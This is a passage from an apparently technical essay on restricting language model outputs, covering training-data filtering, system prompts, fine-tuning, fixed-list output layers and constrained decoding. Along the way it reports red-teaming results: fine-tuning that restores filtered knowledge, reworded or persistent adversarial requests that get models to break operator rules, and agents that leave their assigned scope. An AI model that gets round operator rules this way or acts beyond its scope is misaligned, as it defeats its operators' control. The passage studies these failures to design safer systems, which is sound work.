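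Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, but they depended heavily on the labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors, a small increase in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and training a larger model, which learned the wanted subjects from the remaining text but performed somewhat worse on everything.

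### Training against the unwanted text

Text that a filter removes can still be used in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus, and trained on the rest. Ordinary training steps adjust the weights to make each next token in the text more probable. After every 50 such steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical quarter of what they had removed, to make that text less probable.

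Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table also gives the damage before fine-tuning, measured as the rise in *loss* on exam questions. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text, so a higher loss means a worse model. RMU is an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a subject, and they applied it here to the filtered model.

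| Method | Tokens to undo it, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to undo it, 1.03-billion-parameter model | Rise in loss on medicine (larger model) | Rise in loss on biology (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

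RMU reduces the model's medical ability the most at first, but undoing it takes only slightly more fine-tuning than undoing filtering alone. A test that only measured the finished model's medical ability would rank RMU above DETER, which would be the wrong ranking for a model with public weights. At the larger model size, undoing DETER takes about twenty times as much text as undoing document filtering. DETER also reduces biology ability less than token filtering does.

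These amounts are small in absolute terms. A hundred thousand tokens is about one novel, and two million is about twenty. Every method in the table failed within the limit that Glarou and Jaggi set for the attacker. The figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models here are much smaller and the count stops when a model can predict medical papers, which is easier than passing exams on them. On exam questions, the DETER model still scored lower than the document-filtered one when the attack ended. The method also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly marks a biology paper as medical, the model may lose the paper and then also be trained against it.

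### Why the data does not fix the outputs

Even if the benefits office could train a model on only its 541 approved outputs, the model would still give every other string some probability, just as models do with the alternative token splits that Vieira and colleagues studied. The same is true of the 1913 model. Its training answers all passed a strict vocabulary test, but nothing applies that test to its outputs, and it can still spell "television" from smaller pieces.

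Filtering a subject out of the training data also doesn't stop a model from talking about it. When asked about medicine, Rathi and Radford's models produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer may want wrong answers if the subject is weapons. But for a service that gives advice, a model that answers this way would be worse than one that knew some medicine, unless something else stopped it from answering.

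A model trained on approved answers can also recombine parts of them into a false one. If two approved answers are "Send proof of rent within 28 days" and "Report a change of address within 7 days", the model can write "Send proof of rent within 7 days". Every word comes from approved text, but the deadline is wrong, and a claimant who believes it may give up on a claim that was still in time.

The best measurement of how much filtering the training data matters concerns images, so it applies to text only by analogy. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections of about eight million pictures that differed in their share of unsafe ones, such as violent or sexual images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which asked for something unsafe. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe,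 compared with 16.6% when none of the training images were. Ordinary prompts produced about 1% unsafe images in either case, so filtering made a difference only against people trying to get such images.

Friedrich and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed unsafe pictures by rebuilding the collection with only pictures that four separate classifiers all passed. The rate of unsafe images fell only to 13.6%, and with real photographs in place of computer-generated ones, it rose to 23.1%. They ruled out other explanations and concluded that the generator probably composes unsafe images from parts of safe ones. Some of the remaining unsafe images come from the component that interprets the prompt, which had learned from other data. Replacing it with one designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. Later training on entirely safe pictures raised the original model's rate from 16.6%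 to 25.3%, perhaps because the model got better at generating images in general.

Finally, filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary before each question. The filtered models answered well, though they had never learned the subject. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters most when a model can search the web on its own. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search engine could find the text without the model's help. That is fair when the user only wants a fact, but less so when the user needs it explained or applied.

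### What a filter is good for

Filtering is most useful where the danger lies in specific knowledge and the developer will lose control of the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove a check on the outputs, but to restore filtered knowledge they have to find the missing text. Filtering can also help a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving a sensitive subject out of the model and connecting a database on it only for trusted users. This makes use of the model's ability to draw on information in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

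Filtering the training data works much less well against bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found them no more consistently resistant to tampering than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular. Filtering probably wouldn't stop a model from misleading a claimant either, because no set of documents could be removed to prevent it from getting a deadline wrong.

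The losses are mainly in neighbouring subjects, since the biology that a weapons filter removes overlaps with what a vaccine researcher needs. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can restore a missing subject with fairly little further training. Removing another subject properly, however, requires training the whole model again, so an office that changes its approved answers every few months can't use this method to keep them current.

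*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested filters meant to make a model better at everything, so its results aren't evidence against a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which is meant to make a model worse at one subject. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of raw web pages with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The filters removed spam, repetition and clumsy writing, and were judged by how well the trained models predicted general text. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did best on the raw sample.

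Mohri and colleagues also found that large models improved even when the added documents had all their words in random order, apparently because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appeared together. A model that can learn from scrambled documents might also learn a forbidden subject from the fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford instead found that filters worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, though they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models.

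## Restricting through the model's weights, instructions and output layer

A model trained on filtered data can still produce any string. To restrict its outputs, developers can put instructions before each request, train the model further, or replace its output layer. Instructions and further training make outputs outside the permitted set less probable, but their probability never reaches zero. An output layer that scores only the permitted outputs can't produce any others.

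### Instructions

The operator's instructions, called the *system prompt*, are text that the software puts before the user's message. An instruction such as "discuss only benefits" changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, but so does the user's message. The sampling procedure doesn't check the output against the instruction.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden tasks, gave examples, and included a standard reply to anything out of scope. The researchers asked each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions outside it. They asked the exam questions first in their original wording and then reworded to look relevant. The table gives the English results for five of the models.

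| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message raised Llama's refusal rate for reworded questions to 85%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the same reminder raised the rate from 37% to 94% but lowered the share of on-topic questions the model accepted from 97% to 57%.

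Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question is no longer under its operator's control. That seems harsh, since a model that answers physics questions might still be strict about claimants' records. But their test is too lenient for a system with a permitted set, because it counts a refusal in any words as a success. If the benefits assistant declines a physics question in its own words, it passes the test even though its reply is not one of the 541 permitted replies.

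Models make more mistakes when several instructions apply at once. A shop's chatbot might be allowed to describe products but not to give medical advice, so a customer who asks which lunch suits her diabetes should get descriptions and no advice. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested five models on such requests in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026). The models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases when each policy came up alone, and in 15.9% to 49.3% when the same policies came up together. GPT-5.5 did best. In some of these errors the model withheld something permitted, and the researchers chose combinations that were likely to cause trouble. But requests involving more than one policy are common, making up 47.6% of the 1,000 real chatbot cases that they had people label.

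Nobody in that test was trying to make the models fail. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and hostile users on 1,100 rules that businesses might put in a system prompt. When a user simply asked for something forbidden, the six models clearly broke the rule in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases. The researchers then had a program play a persistent user, trying up to five strategies per rule and up to seven messages per strategy. It got GPT-4o to break 25.1% of the rules and the worst model, Qwen3-8B, to break 84.4%. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model judged the replies, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators. The tested models are also old now, but the gap is so large that an operator shouldn't assume a model will resist attack because it behaves well with ordinary users.

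An agent carries out tasks with software tools, so its permitted set consists of actions. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents built on eight models would obey an instruction to stay within a given scope while pursuing a goal. They did so in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model, and the rates varied widely among the most capable models.

### Further training

Developers can also fine-tune a model to stay in scope. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to perform six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and to answer "I cannot answer that" to arithmetic problems and program-running exercises. They then tested it on new requests of the same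 kinds and on kinds that were not in this training.

With a system prompt alone, the model refused 70% of the arithmetic and program-running requests and 42% of other kinds of out-of-scope request. Fine-tuning it to refuse arithmetic and program-running requests raised the first figure to 95% but lowered the second to 28%. Fine-tuning did much better in experiments with a greater variety of refused requests. That variety is fairly easy to get, since almost everything is out of scope for a narrow assistant.

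A method called Circuit Breakers did better on unfamiliar requests, refusing 79% of them. It trains the model so that its internal values for an unwanted request no longer resemble the original ones, which tends to make the model repeat a few words over and over. Yunis and colleagues reasonably count this as a refusal, but the output is still outside the permitted set, so the benefits office would need another program to detect the gibberish and send the standard message instead. Yunis and colleagues also trained a small classifier that uses the model's internal values to predict whether it should answer. The classifier caught 91% of the unfamiliar requests but wrongly refused 19% of the permitted ones. No method came close to perfect on adversarial prompts.

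Other results look better, at least on familiar topics. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model refused requests on banned topics with over 99% accuracy, except with one dataset, where accuracy fell from 92% to 84%. The test requests came from the same generated collection as the training requests. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a method for models that also take images. The method changes the model's internal values while it runs, and it produced more refusals of out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 comparisons.

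Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of example answers. The model produces replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If there is a permitted set, the program can score each reply by checking whether it belongs to the set. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may receive conflicting instructions from the company's safety policies, the developer, the user and web pages, and must give priority to the most trusted. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* trained models to think about how a request relates to higher-priority instructions before answering. Their performance improved by about 20 percentage points when the request conflicted with those instructions.

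Because the model still uses softmax, none of this training can rule out a forbidden output, and training has less effect as forbidden outputs become rarer. Suppose a request has two possible replies, one permitted and one forbidden, and the permitted one's score is higher by d. The forbidden reply then has a probability of 1/(1 + eᵈ), which is one in a thousand when d is 6.9 and one in a million when d is 13.8. If the reward is 1 for the permitted reply and 0 for the forbidden one, the average reward rises with d at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the permitted reply. This rate is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Training also can't correct an error that never appears in the training samples. A forbidden reply that appears on average once in 10,000 samples has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5,000.

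Suppose the benefits assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, and instructions and training together keep 99.9% of them in its set. On average, ten replies a day fall outside the set, or about 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent, the office can expect a day with no failures about once in 60 years. To reduce failures to one a year, 99.99997% of replies would have to stay in the set. Many of the ten daily failures may be harmless rewordings, but the office can't know that without checking them.

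### Choosing from a fixed list

Developers can replace the ordinary output layer, which scores tokens, with one that scores each permitted output, making the model a classifier. For the benefits office, the layer would produce 541 scores. The model first turns the claimant's message into a *vector*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each of the 541 outputs has its own vector of the same length, learned in training. The software scores each output by taking the dot product of its vector and the message's vector, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It then looks up the approved text for the highest-scoring output and sends it.

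The output layer scores only the 541 predefined outputs, and the model writes none of the reply's text. A hostile message can change which output scores highest, but it can't produce one outside the set. This guarantee holds for every request, regardless of how well the training went, but it requires the layer to score whole outputs. A layer that chose an appointment's office, date and time separately could combine them wrongly, as the booking template can.

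A *ranker* also reads the text of each candidate. It scores each entry on the list together with the request and returns the best one. If staff add an answer about fraud, the ranker can use it at once, whereas a classifier needs further training before it can give a new entry a useful score. An ordinary language model can serve as a ranker if the software feeds it each candidate and reads off the probability it gives to that text. The scores then need a correction for length, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

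Some requests have no good answer on the list, so the system needs a threshold. If the best score falls below it, the office sends the message saying that a person will reply. If the list covers 85% of requests, an assistant that never sent that message would be wrong at least 150 times in 1,000. With a threshold, it might answer 760 of the 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrongly, and pass 240 to staff, including 100 that it could have answered. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but gives staff more work.

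The softmax probabilities can be misleading because they add up to one over the list even when no answer on it fits the request. If one answer scores −5 and the other 540 score −15, the first gets a probability of about 98%, just as it would with scores of 15 and 5. The probability shows only how well an answer fits compared with the others on the list. Developers can deal with this by including many unanswerable requests in the training data, with the standard message as the right answer, or by training a separate classifier to decide whether to answer.

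### Keeping numbers inside a region

Some models produce numbers, such as the settings of a machine, and their permitted sets are usually regions defined by inequalities. Developers often train these models with a penalty for outputs that break a rule. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties, like fine-tuning, don't guarantee that the output for a new input will satisfy the rule. They propose a final layer that turns any internal values into a point in the permitted region.

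Suppose two numbers may add up to at most 10. The layer starts from a fixed permitted point, say (2, 2), and the network supplies a direction, say (1, 2), and a fraction between 0 and 1. A line from (2, 2) in that direction reaches the limit at (4, 6). If the fraction is 0.5, the layer returns the halfway point, (3, 4). The result is always permitted if the permitted region is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

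Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, let the network produce any point and then move it if it breaks a rule. If the rule is a·y ≤ b, where y is the network's output and a and b define the rule, the layer returns

y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. In one of their examples, the first number must be at least as large as the second, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. For the output (3, 5), a·y is 2 and ‖a‖² is also 2. The layer therefore subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). It leaves a point that already obeys the rule where it is. The rule may depend on the input, and a more general formula handles several rules at once, provided that some point satisfies them all and that none of their a vectors is a combination of the others.

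Min and Azizan prove that a large enough network with their layer can still come as close as desired to any continuous function that obeys the rules, on a bounded, closed set of inputs. This extends the universal approximation theorem, which covers ordinary networks and does not require the function to obey any rules. With one rule, the layer moves a forbidden point to the nearest permitted one, which never takes it further from a permitted target. If the ordinary network is always within 0.01 of the target, so is the restricted one. With several rules the error may grow, but only by a limited factor, so a closer approximation by the ordinary network can make up for it.

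The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In Min and Azizan's experiments, training found good ones. On a task of fitting a curve while avoiding certain regions, their network never entered those regions and had about a twelfth of an ordinary network's error. In a simulation of steering around obstacles, their network broke no safety rules and had an average cost of 519, compared with 948 for a standard safe controller. A network trained with penalties had a lower average cost, 480, but broke the safety rules.

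These methods are hard to transfer to text because they rely on distance. If the right number is 4.1, 4 is nearly right, and changing a numerical output slightly usually does little harm. But "You are now eligible" and "You are not eligible" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings. Sentences also have no equivalent of convexity, since a mixture of two approved answers may be false. A text system therefore has to score each permitted output separately, or check as it writes that its partial output can still become one of them.

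### Smart Reply

Google tried both approaches in Smart Reply, a feature of its email app Inbox that suggested three short replies to a message. Smart Reply predates today's language models, but it is a useful example because Google published the details of two versions and because the permitted set was far larger than the benefits office's.

In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain why Google needed a predefined set of replies. A model trained on real e-mail suggested replies such as "thanks hon!", and removing rude words from its vocabulary wouldn't have prevented "Leave me alone". They started with the most frequent sentences in anonymised e-mails, a few million in all, and reduced close variants to a common form. They then defined about 100 groups by intent, such as thanking or apologising, and gave three to five examples for each. An algorithm spread these labels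 to other replies that shared words and phrases. It then drew 100 unlabelled replies at random as possible new groups, and repeated the process until it found no new groups. Human raters checked whether the leading replies in each group belonged there.

The 2016 version of Smart Reply composed a reply word by word but considered only continuations that led to a reply in the set. To save time, it kept only the most promising beginnings at each step. When it kept 16, it found the same best reply as a search of the whole set 93% of the time, and otherwise it found another permitted reply. A separate network determined whether to show suggestions, and they appeared for about 11% of messages. The system never showed two replies from the same group, and if its leading suggestions were all positive, it replaced the third with a negative one. Without these rules for variety, people clicked suggestions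 about 7.5% less often. Smart Reply helped write 10% of replies sent from the app on mobile phones.

In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) replaced the word-by-word search with a ranker. They computed a vector for every permitted reply in advance. When an e-mail arrived, the system only had to compute a vector for it and find the replies with the highest dot products. They trained the ranker on groups of up to 50 e-mails with their real replies and, for each e-mail, treated the other replies in the group as wrong answers.

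The first ranker tested with users got only 67% as many clicks as the 2016 version because it gave high scores to long, very specific replies. When an e-mail asked whether someone had managed to print a document, it would suggest "It's printed" instead of "Yes, I did". Adding a bonus for replies that are common in general raised the figure to 88%. Improving the training data and using other parts of the e-mail, such as the subject line, raised it to 104%. The final version took 1% as long to run as the 2016 version.

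Google moved the restriction for speed, because searching through possible continuations had taken up most of the computing time. A model trained to write replies also needed corrections before it could rank them well. Neither version could suggest a reply outside the set, so safety didn't require the change. The ranker is probably easier to verify, though, because it returns an entry from a stored list, whereas the older software had to follow the permitted continuations correctly at every word.

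### Wrong answers and missing ones

In one of Henderson and colleagues' tests, the ranker had to find the real reply to an e-mail among 99 replies to other e-mails. The best version ranked it first 52% of the time. Some of the other replies would have done just as well, and current models would surely score higher, but an exact output layer does not prevent a model from choosing the wrong entry. Such errors were tolerable in Smart Reply because the user chose what to send and could quickly dismiss a poor suggestion. The benefits assistant sends its choice straight to the claimant, who may not know that it is wrong. A hostile user can also try to make it pick the wrong entry, which matters more when the entries are actions such as cancelling an appointment.

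A longer list covers more requests, but with diminishing returns. In a sample of 10 million short e-mail replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Smart Reply could leave those to the user, who could type anything. A claimant who asks how much she will receive if she works eleven hours next week needs a figure that depends on her rent, savings and children's ages, and no one can write out an approved answer for every combination. To answer her, the office needs a permitted set defined by rules, and a model that can build a reply from parts while following those rules.

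## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Constrained decoding lets a model build a reply from parts without leaving the permitted set. Before the software draws each token, it works out which tokens can still lead to a permitted output and gives every other token a probability of zero. The 2016 version of Smart Reply did something similar with its stored list, but the technique also works for sets far too large to list. Companies that sell access to language models now offer constrained decoding as a standard feature.

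### Masking the booking form

Suppose the benefits assistant writes each booking as an office, a date and a time, such as "Northern, 12 May, 10:00". The 480 permitted forms make a *prefix tree*, in which each branch is a possible next piece of text. Three branches leave the root, one for each office. Each office leads to 20 dates, and each date leads to 8 times. If every value is a single token and we leave out the commas, the tree has 1 + 3 + 60 + 480 = 544 nodes.

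A claimant asks for an appointment at the northern office on 12 May. At the first step, the model assigns "Certainly" a probability of 0.60, "Northern" 0.18, and "Southern" and "Central" 0.01 each. The rest of the vocabulary shares the other 0.20. Only the three office names are on the tree, so the software sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then divides the three office probabilities by their sum, 0.20, which gives 0.90 for "Northern" and 0.05 for each of the others. If it draws "Northern", it adds the word to the text, runs the model again, and repeats the procedure with the 20 dates, then with the 8 times. After the time, the only token allowed is the one that ends the output.

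In practice, the software applies the mask before softmax by replacing each blocked token's score with minus infinity. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, softmax then gives that token a probability of zero.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a short proof that any output that finishes under the mask is in the permitted set, whatever the model's scores and whatever the user wrote. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text is the beginning of some permitted output, and it allows the end marker only when the text so far is itself a permitted output. A permitted output can still be the wrong answer. In the example, the assistant has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong office.

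For each request, the office could also rebuild the tree from the appointments that are still free, so that the assistant could never offer a slot that is already taken.

### Trees, automata and grammars

A prefix tree needs a separate path for every permitted output, which is impractical for a template with ten trillion completed versions. A *finite automaton*, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, avoids this by merging points that have the same continuations. The dates that may follow an office are the same for all three offices, so the booking form needs only four states: waiting for an office, waiting for a date, waiting for a time, and finished. If the northern office closes on Wednesday afternoons, two more states are enough to track whether the form is for that office and a Wednesday, so the mask can block the afternoon times that a plain template would allow.

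A finite automaton cannot check brackets that nest to any depth, because it cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets. Search queries such as "housing AND (rent OR mortgage)" therefore need a parser that adds an entry to a stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Among the open-source tools, Outlines turns regular expressions into automata, while XGrammar accepts grammars. LLGuidance combines a general parsing algorithm with a prefix tree of the model's whole vocabulary.

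Two grammars that permit the same strings always produce the same masks, but one may take far more work to process. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for strings made of the letters a and b. The first adds one letter at a time. The second joins any two shorter strings, so it can build the same string in a huge number of ways. An engine that records every way of building the string does a constant amount of work per token with the first grammar, but with the second it has to add 499,500 entries at the thousandth letter. These extra entries never change the mask, which always allows both letters because every string of a's and b's is permitted.

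The number of states also depends on the kind of automaton. A deterministic automaton is in one state at a time, whereas a nondeterministic one can be in several at once and may need far fewer states. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, built both kinds for a grammar of SQL database queries. Reading one character at a time, the nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 states and the deterministic one 57,263. When they rebuilt both to read the model's tokens, the nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

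### Tokens, dead ends and length limits

A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain the end of a date, a comma and the first digit of the time, while another may contain only the "Nor" of "Northern". The software therefore has to check each candidate token against the grammar character by character.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a formal language with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". After the tokens "b" and "v", the parser has not yet received a complete operator, but the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, has already narrowed the possibilities to three. The next token may therefore start with "a", "l" or "o", but not with "x".

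Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow, so most tools do much of the checking in advance. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, Dang and colleagues measured 1.83 milliseconds per token with a mask and 1.69 without, an 8% slowdown. A mask can also save time. In Özgü and colleagues' test on SQL, masked outputs took 3.9 seconds on average and unrestricted ones took 5.2, probably because the mask stopped the model from adding text around the query.

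A mask also has to avoid dead ends. Suppose the northern office has no free times on 13 May. A mask that checks only whether the date is on the list will let the model choose it, and at the next step no permitted token will be left. The software then has to give up or go back and try another date. If the software uses an automaton, it can prevent this before generation starts by working backwards from the finished state and removing every state that has no route to it.

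A limit on the length of the output causes a different failure. Masks usually ensure that the text can still be completed, but not that it can be completed within the remaining tokens. The problem often arises with JSON, a data format in which curly brackets enclose named fields. The mask allows a model to keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit with all of them unclosed. Dang and colleagues found that ordinary masking with a 128-token limit produced valid JSON only about 95% of the time.

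They fixed this by also calculating, for each state and number of remaining tokens, whether the model can still finish in time. All their outputs were then valid, and the slowdown was 10% instead of 8%. Such a mask may force the model to close a form before including everything the user needs, so a generous limit is still better. For the booking form, the office can set the limit to the number of characters in the longest form, plus one for the end marker, which is enough even if the model spells every word letter by letter.

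### What the commercial interfaces guarantee

Developers usually restrict a commercial model by sending a schema with their request. The schema lists the fields the JSON output must have and the type of value in each, such as a whole number or one of several listed words. The provider's software converts the schema into a grammar and blocks any token the grammar doesn't allow.

OpenAI added this feature in 2024. Its older "JSON mode" produced valid JSON but not necessarily the fields the developer wanted. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new GPT-4o model with the feature scored 100% on a test of complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%. The comparison overstates the effect of the mask, since OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better.

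OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the companies' developer guides, both warn that, despite the guarantee, the output may not match the schema if it reaches the length limit or the model refuses the request for safety reasons. The interface marks such replies, and the benefits office's software would have to check for the mark and send the standard message instead.

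Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that outputs will match the capitalisation of listed values. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. Most programs can ignore the difference, but a check that compares outputs with the list character by character would reject the reply.

Some rules have no effect on the mask. Anthropic's interface can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number, or a limit on the length of a text, and it returns an error if the schema contains one. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by removing the rule from the schema and adding it to the field's description, where the model can read it. The model is then unlikely to break a rule such as "at most 60 minutes", but it still can. Some of these libraries therefore also check the finished output against the original schema.

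Other services drop rules less openly. The data company Databricks says in its guide, *Structured outputs*, that its models don't enforce limits on length or size. In February 2026, dottxt, which sells a competing service, reported that Google's Gemini silently ignored any part of a schema it didn't support. Returning an error is much safer, because the developer then knows that a rule isn't in force. If a service doesn't return errors for unsupported rules, developers can test each rule by asking the model for an output that breaks it.

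Schemas can also be too complex to convert. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and it stops any conversion that takes longer than 180 seconds. It stores a converted grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so only the first request with a new schema is slow. An office that rebuilds the list of free appointments for every claimant would face this delay repeatedly, because each new list requires a new schema. It may prefer to keep a fixed schema with all 480 forms and check afterwards whether the chosen slot is free.

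Whoever writes the grammar or schema can steer a model towards harmful text, so operators shouldn't accept one from users they don't trust.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Besides blocking forbidden outputs, a mask can make some permitted outputs much more likely, relative to others, than they were in the original model. Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes three digits, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability. The permitted strings are those with exactly one 1, namely 001, 010 and 100. The model gives each a probability of 1/8, so sampling without a mask and discarding the forbidden strings would produce each permitted string a third of the time.

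With a mask, both digits are allowed at the first step because each can lead to a permitted string, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. If the first digit is 1, the mask forces the other two to be 0, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2. If the first digit is 0, the second can be either, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. This makes 100 twice as likely as each of the others. Without the mask, a string starting with 1 would be forbidden three times out of four, compared with two times out of four for one starting with 0, and the mask doesn't account for this difference.

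The same thing can happen with the booking form. Suppose a claimant asks for the Southgate office, which has closed and whose work has moved to the northern office. The model gives "South" a probability of 0.6, but it would nearly always complete it as "Southgate" and would add "ern" only 2% of the time. It gives "North" a probability of 0.1 and would add "ern" 90% of the time. Ignoring the central office, the mask permits only "South" and "North", so the software picks "South" with a probability of 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and then has to complete it as "Southern". But the model's own probabilities for the complete names are 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for "Southern" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "Northern", so without the mask, 88% of its permitted answers would be "Northern".

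To reproduce the model's own preferences among permitted outputs, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that it leads to one of them. Let x be the text so far, v a possible next token, and p(v | x) the model's probability for it. Let h(xv) be the probability that the model, continuing from x and v without a mask, ends with a permitted output. The correct probability of v is then

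p(v | x) × h(xv) / Σ p(w | x) × h(xw),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. In the three-digit example, h is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a first digit of 1. The formula gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, and each of the three strings ends up with 1/3.

An ordinary mask gives the right probabilities only if h is the same for every token it lets through. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far real models' probabilities under a mask are from the right ones. It used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common, and is 1/6, or about 0.17, in the three-digit example. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON schemas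 with 3 to 24 permitted outputs.

They also prove that a common way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, does not change this distortion.

With sequences of nested brackets, the distance reached 0.996. This is less worrying than it looks, because without a mask Qwen3-8B would have produced a valid sequence only about once in ten million attempts. There is little reason to preserve the relative probabilities of outputs that a model almost never produces. The distortion matters more when the model often produces permitted outputs without a mask and their relative probabilities are meaningful.

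Operators can also reduce it by making the model more likely to stay in the set without a mask, which brings h close to 1 for every token that matters. Anthropic adds instructions about the required format to every structured request, which should help.

### Correcting the distortion

For a small permitted set, the software can calculate h exactly. It runs the model at every point of the prefix tree, works out the probability of each complete output, and adds these up towards the root. Nie and colleagues did this for sets of up to 2,000 strings and removed the distortion entirely. For the booking form, this would take up to 544 model runs per request instead of 4, though many could run at once. The result amounts to ranking all 480 forms by their probability, as a ranker does.

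Large sets require approximating h. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating h exactly for any grammar is at least as hard as counting the strings of a given length that the grammar can generate, a problem with no known fast solution. The simplest approximation, looking one token further ahead, reduced the distance by 14% in a test on brackets but increased it on three JSON schemas. Letting the model write eight trial continuations for each possible token nearly eliminated the distance on brackets, but took about 86 extra model runs per output token.

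Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several outputs side by side. Whenever the mask removes part of the probability for an output's next token, the software multiplies that output's weight by the share that remains. In the three-digit example, eight masked outputs would include, on average, four copies of 100 and two each of 001 and 010. The mask forces two digits of 100, each with an original probability of 1/2, so each copy has a weight of 1/4. It forces only one digit of 001 and 010, so each of their copies has a weight of 1/2. Each string therefore has a total weight of 1, which removes the distortion. During generation, the software repeatedly redraws the group according to the weights, so that promising outputs replace unpromising ones. With few outputs, this corrects the distortion only roughly.

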